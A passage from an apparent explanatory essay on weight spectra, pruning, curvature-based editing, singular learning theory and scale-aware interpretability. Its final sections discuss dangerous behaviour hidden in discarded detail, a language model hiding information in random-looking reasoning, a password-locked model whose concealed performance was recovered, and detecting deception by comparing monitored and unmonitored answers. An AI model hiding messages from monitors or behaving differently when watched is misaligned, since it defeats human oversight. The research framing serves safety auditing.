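The last row is the best-known case in which deletion helps. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced single matrices with approximations that kept only the largest components, often removing over 90 per cent of them without retraining. The large gain for GPT-J was not typical. Llama 2's accuracy on the same questions rose only from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent, and GPT-J's accuracy on another set fell from 19.6 to 19.5 per cent. For each task, they also used separate validation questions to search for the best matrix to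 reduce and the best amount to remove. GPT-J became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Sharma and colleagues then kept only the small components. On questions the model had got right only after the deletion, it now gave common words such as "the", or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes the gains to removing learned word associations that compete with the right answer. If so, the deleted components hurt performance on these questions but were not random noise.

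In other cases small components are useful. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia. In the feedforward matrices, losing the smallest tenth did more damage than losing some of the middle tenths. They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, but removing it beforehand made no clear difference to the final result. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because fine-tuning can compensate for components removed beforehand.

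*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) explains how a small component can have a large effect. The unembedding is the last matrix in a language model and produces a score for every possible next token. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Slightly raising one score and lowering the other barely changes the full list of scores, but it can decide which word scores higher. In ten models, Xu changed the final state along the 5 per cent of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values. On average, the loss changed several times as much as for random changes of the same length, although a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess.

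### Random weights that a network needs

An experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs shows that a network can depend on a weight matrix that is pure noise. Staats and colleagues trained two similar networks but froze the first two layers of one at their random starting weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the partly frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed the smaller singular values in those two layers until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50 per cent, while the partly frozen one fell to chance.

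The frozen layers had learned nothing, and their singular values followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. But the later layers had learned to use the outputs of those particular random weights. Deleting a matrix may therefore break the network even if the matrix passes every test for randomness. Replacing it with fresh random weights would probably also fail, because the later layers would receive inputs they were not trained on. The Gaussian-residual claim can therefore hold here even though the sufficiency claim fails.

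### Sorting by curvature instead of size

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked components of the weights by curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move either way along a direction. Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large dataset, which reverses the order. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 for each of 10,000 examples, and another has curvature 100 for a single memorised example and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01, so the direction shared by all the examples ranks higher.

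They used an approximation called K-FAC to make the calculation feasible. For each matrix, it requires only the covariance A of the inputs and the covariance G of the gradients at the outputs. Each component pairs an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of G, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, in three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B.

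The edited model recited 3.4 per cent of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9 per cent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
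| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one maths problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The low-curvature part of the weights evidently contains more than memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic depends on memorised sums or on precise mechanisms that few inputs use.

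Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts, dropping by 78 per cent on questions about companies' chief executives. In the earlier rank-reduction experiments, accuracy had risen most on rare facts. The two studies used different models and cuts, but their conflicting results make it hard to say in general what the fine part of the weights contains. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) reviews this literature and finds no agreement on what the large and small components each do.

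The sufficiency claim is better supported in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10 per cent of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6 per cent of the mislabelled images their false label. Afterwards, it gave 3.5 per cent their false label and 66.5 per cent their true one. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, so the removed part had been harming generalisation. The edit undid only part of the damage, since a network trained without false labels reached 77.2 per cent.

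On the image classifier, ranking by curvature clearly beat ranking by singular value, which raised accuracy only to 67.8 per cent. On the 7B language model, the two methods suppressed recitation about equally well. In both cases, the researchers needed known examples of memorisation to choose which layers to edit.

K-FAC estimates the Fisher information, so this edit comes close to applying Bayesian renormalisation to a real model. But that scheme discards only parameters that the data barely determine. In the example with 10,000 training examples, the Fisher information along the memorised direction averages only 0.01 per example but totals 100, enough to fix the parameter to within about 0.1, so removing that direction discards something the network has learned. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to confine new edits to low-curvature directions, to protect a model's existing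 abilities. The losses in arithmetic and rare facts suggest that this protection is weaker for some abilities than others.

### No gap at which to cut

A clean split into signal and noise needs a gap in the spectrum, and many trained matrices have none. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, cites spectra that Staats and colleagues measured as evidence of a long tail without a sharp drop. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own threshold. Dmitry Vaintrob, of the Principles of Intelligence group, cites fits in which most singular values follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i raised to a power between about −0.3 and −0.5.

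Suppose the power is −0.4 and the matrix has 4,096 singular values, the largest being 1:

| Values kept | Smallest value kept | Share of total squared size |
|---|---|---|
| 41 (1%) | 0.23 | 28% |
| 410 (10%) | 0.09 | 56% |
| 2,048 (50%) | 0.05 | 84% |

Beyond the 41st value, each is less than 1 per cent smaller than the one before, so the spectrum gives no reason to choose one cut over another. Fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that is spread even more evenly across components. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that about 73 to 78 per cent of the components of these changes are needed to account for 90 per cent of their squared size. Even so, much of the models' reliance on shortcuts, cues that happen to match the right answer in the training data, was in the small components.

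The lack of a gap is a problem for the picture of a few outliers above a random bulk, but renormalisation does not need a gap. The kernel spectrum 1/i² has none either, and the number of training examples sets its cutoff. The experiments above also delete components without correcting the remaining parameters, whereas renormalisation would correct them. For weight matrices, nobody has yet derived a cutoff from the amount of data or a rule for correcting the remaining parameters.

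### Clusters with random-looking scatter

In January 2026, Vaintrob described a small network in which a coarse pattern and fine scatter are easy to see. Each input is a list of d numbers, one per feature. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to each. The network has to output the list without the noise. It has one hidden layer of h neurons and trains on unlimited data, so no noise comes from a finite training set.

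Each feature has one weight into and one weight out of each hidden neuron. Vaintrob plotted each pair of weights as a point on a plane. After training, the points formed a few clusters, one near zero and the others well away from it. When there were more neurons than features, the points within each cluster nearly coincided. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the clusters remained, but the points within them looked randomly scattered.

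The explanation comes from magnets. Suppose three spins have lower energy the more pairs of them point in opposite directions. If the first is up and the second is down, the third must match one of them. No arrangement makes all three pairs opposite, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy, with two opposite pairs. Physicists call this frustration. Four spins in a square, where only neighbours interact this way, are not frustrated because they can alternate between up and down, and only two arrangements have the lowest energy. A large frustrated magnet can have an enormous number of arrangements with nearly the lowest energy, and most of them look disordered.

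The features in the network conflict in a similar way. Each would ideally have its own neurons, but there are more features than neurons, so they have to share. In Vaintrob's simplified theory, choosing each feature's neurons at random is close to optimal. The overlaps between features then vary by chance. If each feature used a tenth of the 1,024 neurons, for example, two features would share about 10 neurons, give or take 3. Each weight shifts slightly to compensate for its own set of overlaps. Many small overlaps contribute to each shift, so the central limit theorem predicts Gaussian scatter within every cluster in the limit of a large network.

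The experiment only partly confirmed this prediction. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer ones had extra structure and may each have contained two kinds of point. Vaintrob suggests that the network was too small and that the theory does not capture some subtler order. A version with a more standard nonlinearity and loss produced clusters whose points depended on one another, and describing these requires a more complicated form of mean-field theory.

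The scatter also differs from ordinary noise. Once the coarse pattern is fixed, there is usually only one best setting of the fine weights near it, so the pattern determines the scatter. Fresh Gaussian noise of the same size would look the same on the plot, but it would raise the loss because it would not compensate for the actual overlaps. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the Gaussian-residual claim but does not test the sufficiency claim.

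### Mean-field theory and singular learning theory

The lack of a gap also matters in a dispute between two theories of what networks learn. Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, concerns Bayesian learners and describes how many weight settings fit the data almost perfectly. For small ε, the share of settings with a loss within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly as ε^α, where α is called the learning coefficient.

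Take a network with a single weight w. If the loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and α is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 over a range ten times as wide, and α is 1/4. With P training examples, the learner in effect gives each candidate solution a cost of

P × loss + α log P

It therefore favours the solution with the smallest α among those that fit equally well. On average, its loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about α/P when the network can represent the true answer exactly.

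The theory's supporters have a strong case. Ordinary statistical formulas assume that every weight matters and set α to half the number of weights. Many changes to a network's weights leave its output unchanged, and Watanabe's theorems account for this at any finite width, without Gaussian assumptions. Researchers can also estimate α around the weights of a trained network. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery used such estimates to track the complexity of what networks learned about modular addition, both when the networks memorised and when they generalised. Timaeus, a research organisation that develops the theory's applications, measures how parts of a language model respond to small changes in the training data.

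Vaintrob accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe realistic networks. The theorems assume that the number of weights stays fixed while the amount of data grows, and in the worst case the data needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. One of Vaintrob's two main examples is a two-layer linear network that learns a given matrix. The theory treats each singular value s of the matrix as either zero or clearly nonzero, which requires P·s² to be far above some threshold for every nonzero s.

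Under the table's power law, if P puts the 200th singular value exactly at the threshold, about 87 per cent of the values, from the 12th to the 3,557th, have P·s² within a factor of ten of the threshold. These values are neither negligible nor clearly established. Vaintrob reports that for such spectra the theory fails to predict even how the cost grows with the amount of data.

The other example is modular addition. In the mean-field account, the penalty is a fixed amount per neuron. That amount depends on the whole distribution of neurons, not on the geometry around any single best setting of the weights.

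The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about how to explain them. The share of weight settings within ε of the best loss is well defined for every ε, so researchers can measure how fast it shrinks as ε falls, whether or not it follows a single power law. Vaintrob praises the results from Timaeus but regards them as thermodynamic-style measurements that would make sense without singular learning theory. The theory makes the testable prediction that estimates of α should settle at a constant value as P grows, but according to Vaintrob they do not in the cases of most interest. He still hopes that renormalisation could reconcile the theories, if removing enough fine detail left a few relevant variables to which singular learning theory applied.

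## What could a coarse description offer interpretability and safety?

A language model can have billions of weights, so nobody can check it for dangerous behaviour by inspecting them one at a time. Interpretability researchers have to work with a shorter description, which always leaves something out. In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed using renormalisation to decide what to leave out and to limit how much the omissions can matter, an approach they call scale-aware interpretability.

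### The network's cutoff and the analyst's

The proposal distinguishes two kinds of renormalisation. A network performs implicit renormalisation on information during training and use. A language model, for example, tracks setting and topic over long stretches of text, and grammar over short ones. An analyst performs explicit renormalisation on the trained network afterwards, for instance by grouping its neurons into clusters or keeping only the kernel modes with the largest eigenvalues. Greenspan and colleagues say that there is far less research on explicit renormalisation.

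A network has limited data and size, so it learns structure only down to a certain level of detail. The analyst's tool also has a limit, such as the number of patterns it can use. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a good tool should resolve detail down to the finest level at which the network has learned real structure, and no further.

The kernel example with eigenvalues and squared coefficients of 1/i² and 100 training examples shows why. The learned coefficient for mode i has an average, which comes from the correct function, and a random part that varies between training sets. From the earlier formulas, the average is about 64/i times the typical size of the random part. For mode 10 the average is about six times larger, for mode 64 the two are equal, and for mode 1,000 the random part is about 16 times larger. An analyst who stops at mode 10 misses patterns that the learner has reliably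 picked up, but continuing to mode 1,000 means mostly interpreting chance features of the training sample, which would still interest someone looking for memorised data.

### One feature becomes several

Analysts using sparse autoencoders can already adjust the level of detail by changing the size of the dictionary of patterns. A small dictionary might have one pattern for scientists, while a larger one might have separate patterns for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to physical systems in which quantities that look identical at low resolution can be told apart at higher resolution.

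But changing the dictionary's size changes more than the level of detail. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted patterns from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some could replace a similar pattern already there, while others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance by adding information it had been missing. They also found that patterns from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of patterns from a smaller one. "Einstein", for example, might be a mixture of "scientist", "German" and "famous". A fine pattern can therefore belong to several coarse ones, whereas each spin belongs to only one block when physicists coarse-grain a magnet.

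Matryoshka autoencoders are an attempt to build in the hierarchy. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each has to reconstruct the network's activity on its own, which pushes the patterns in the smallest dictionary to be general. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this substantially reduced feature splitting in the language model Gemma-2-2B. It also reduced absorption, where a general pattern stays inactive in cases that a more specific one covers. However, the nested design does not guarantee that the same patterns appear in every training run. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical autoencoders also do not show which fine pattern belongs to which coarse one. An analyst needs this information for renormalisation, to know which fine variables to average together.

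### What a guarantee would need

The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want requires a list of coarse features, a cutoff, a measurable behaviour, and a limit ε on how much the discarded detail can change that behaviour. Proving that the limit holds is the difficult part.

It is easy to bound how much a discarded component could change the output by multiplying the layers' worst-case growth factors, but the result is too loose to be useful. If a network has 30 layers and each can enlarge a small disturbance by a factor of at most 1.5, the bound for the whole network is 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000. This allows a discarded component of size 0.01 to change the output by up to 1,900, even if disturbances hardly grow in practice.

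Physicists get tighter bounds from locality, meaning that parts of a system mainly affect their neighbours. A badly chosen coarse-graining can destroy locality. Removing every other spin from a chain leaves a simple chain, but removing spins from a two-dimensional grid in the same way leaves a description in which distant spins interact directly. Dropping those interactions restores locality but makes the description inexact. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a neighbour in a neural network.

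For language models, the guarantee is still a plan. The proposal needs a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks, but leaves both for future work. The percolation data described earlier could help test them. The nearest existing results are the ridge flow, which covers kernel regression, and Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on replacing fine modes with noise, which covers idealised Bayesian networks.

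The plan follows the history of sparse autoencoders. Researchers first built a toy model of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Less than a year later, according to Greenspan and colleagues, sparse autoencoders had become a mainstream tool. This history shows that a theoretical idea can quickly become useful, but also that a tool can become popular without any guarantee that its features are the ones the network uses.

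### Finding features with the tangent kernel

The tool closest to the theory uses the empirical tangent kernel, which researchers calculate from a trained network's weights. On a given dataset, each eigenmode of this kernel assigns a number to every example, so an analyst can check whether a mode is large where some feature is present and small elsewhere. No theorem predicts such a match, because these networks change too much during training for the Gaussian limit to apply. Jennifer Lin (2025) tested the conjecture that such matches occur in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*.

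The first test used a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 29. Such networks use waves at 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so the waves in the first number make up a family of 28. Lin found that the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 modes and again after the next 56, so each block of 56 could hold two families. The table shows how much each block overlaps with two of the families, with 28 as the maximum score.

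| Modes | Waves in the first number | Waves in the sum | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 57 to 112 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first row is weak evidence about learning, because the input format and the symmetry of the task made those modes match the waves before training began. The second row is better evidence, because the overlap with waves in the sum was small at the start and grew fastest around the time the network began to generalise. The second block also contained waves in the difference between the two numbers, and these waves mostly cancel in the output. A large eigenvalue can therefore belong to a pattern that the network computes but hardly uses in its answers.

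A small transformer gave a similar result. It used only a few frequencies, which depended on its random starting weights. In a run with two frequencies, the leading modes in several layers scored at least 3.86 out of 4, compared with at most 0.16 for random directions.

The ICML 2026 version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* also covers a real language model, Gemma-3-270M. Lin took 1,024 short excerpts from TinyStories and labelled the model's predicted next word with 14 grammatical features, such as "noun" or "past tense". Lin then calculated the top 25 kernel modes for each of the model's 18 layers, using one weight matrix per layer. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of each layer's activity, the directions in which it varies most.

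The measure was the probability that a random example with the feature scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Lin used half of the examples to choose the best mode for each feature and the other half to score it. The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features:

| Feature | Best kernel mode | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
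| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The average advantage over all 14 was only about 0.03. Principal components are also a modest baseline, since sparse autoencoders were developed partly to improve on them. Lin did not compare the kernel with an autoencoder because the dataset was probably too small to train one, and sees the kernel's ability to work with so little data as an advantage.

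These experiments show correlations, and Lin notes that they do not establish that changing the modes would change the model's behaviour. Researchers at Principles of Intelligence, where Lin works, have since tried this on modular addition. They converted the modes for waves in the sum into directions in weight space and removed those directions. Accuracy fell far more than after a random removal of equal size, though they gave no figures. This suggests that the network needs these directions. Testing the sufficiency claim would require keeping the leading directions and replacing everything else with noise.

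The same organisation has applied a related method to problems closer to safety. The method searches for small weight changes that have a large effect inside the network, without anyone specifying which behaviour to look for. In one test, a version of Llama3-70B performed well only when given a password. Using fewer than 64 prompts, the method recovered 85 per cent of the locked performance without the password. This result is more practical than the kernel's match with grammar, but the method involves no coarse-graining and gives no bound on what it misses.

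### Danger in the discarded detail

Safety researchers often care most about rare behaviour, and a rare failure barely affects the average loss. A coarse description chosen to preserve average performance could therefore omit what an auditor needs to find. This concern is realistic, since the low-curvature weights discussed earlier held rare facts and some arithmetic.

Greenspan and colleagues respond that relevance depends on the behaviour one measures. An auditor worried about deception should require the coarse description to preserve a measure of deception, not just the average loss. They add that even a weak or conjectural bound would help by limiting how much dangerous behaviour could be hidden in small-scale detail. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires a bound that nobody has for a real model, and it protects only against dangers that someone has thought to measure.

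Detail that looks random can also carry a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a random string of bits, and the sender flips a bit wherever the message has a 1. The result passes every test for randomness, but the receiver can still decode the message. Greenspan and colleagues mention a version of this problem, in which a language model hides information in apparently random words of its written reasoning. A residual that looks like Gaussian noise could contain information that a later part of the network decodes. A bound on the residual's effects would rule this out, even though testing whether it looks Gaussian would not.

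In an online discussion in 2025, a reader suggested checking for hidden messages with several coarse descriptions, since one might reveal what another misses. Greenspan liked the idea but doubted that anyone could list all possible descriptions.

### The missing cutoff

A physicist who read one of the group's early posts objected that it never specified a cutoff. Particle physicists first choose a cutoff that removes the troublesome fine detail. They then redefine the theory's constants so that predictions don't depend on the cutoff, which means there is nothing to correct if no cutoff was chosen.

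In the kernel example, if an analyst removes all modes above 200 and raises the ridge to compensate, the predicted halfway point between learned and unlearned modes stays near mode 64. If the analyst removes the modes without raising the ridge, the halfway point moves to about mode 86.

The group replied that the research mainly aims to find the right scale. It proposed the ratio of depth to width as one possible cutoff and suggested that the data might provide another. For kernel regression, the ridge flow already provides both a cutoff and a correction, so the objection does not rule out the whole idea, though it still applies to language models.

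The lack of a cutoff also makes the programme hard to refute. Greenspan and colleagues list several reasons why discarding fine detail might damage a network's performance, including the wrong scale, the wrong cutoff and the wrong notion of relevance. Each would be a fault in the particular method, so one could always keep the general idea and try again. A fair test would have to specify the scale, the cutoff and the notion of relevance in advance.

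### What renormalisation can explain

Castellani and Margoni (2022), in *Renormalization Group Methods*, argue that the mathematics of renormalisation cannot explain a physical phenomenon without a physical interpretation. Magnets and boiling liquids, for example, can have the same exponents, so someone who knows only the exponents cannot tell which system they describe. Similarly, two language models might improve with data at the same rate even though only one has learned to deceive its users. The argument is closely related to the earlier objection by Lin and colleagues that someone must first choose what a coarse description should predict.

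The group at Principles of Intelligence largely accepted Castellani's argument in its 2025 roadmap. The group expects any explanation of a network to need facts about the data, architecture and training as well as the mathematics. Renormalisation is therefore less of a shortcut, since much of the work would be establishing those facts for each kind of model.

The roadmap also left open whether a concept such as deception appears at any natural scale of a network. Deception involves a relation among what a model represents as true, what it tells someone and what it is trying to achieve. These could be at different levels of detail, and then no single cutoff would isolate deception as a feature. An auditor might still be able to measure deceptive behaviour from outside, for instance by comparing a model's answers when it appears to be monitored with its answers when it does not. A bound on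 that difference would be useful even if nobody found a deception feature, but it would cover only the kind of deception the comparison detects.
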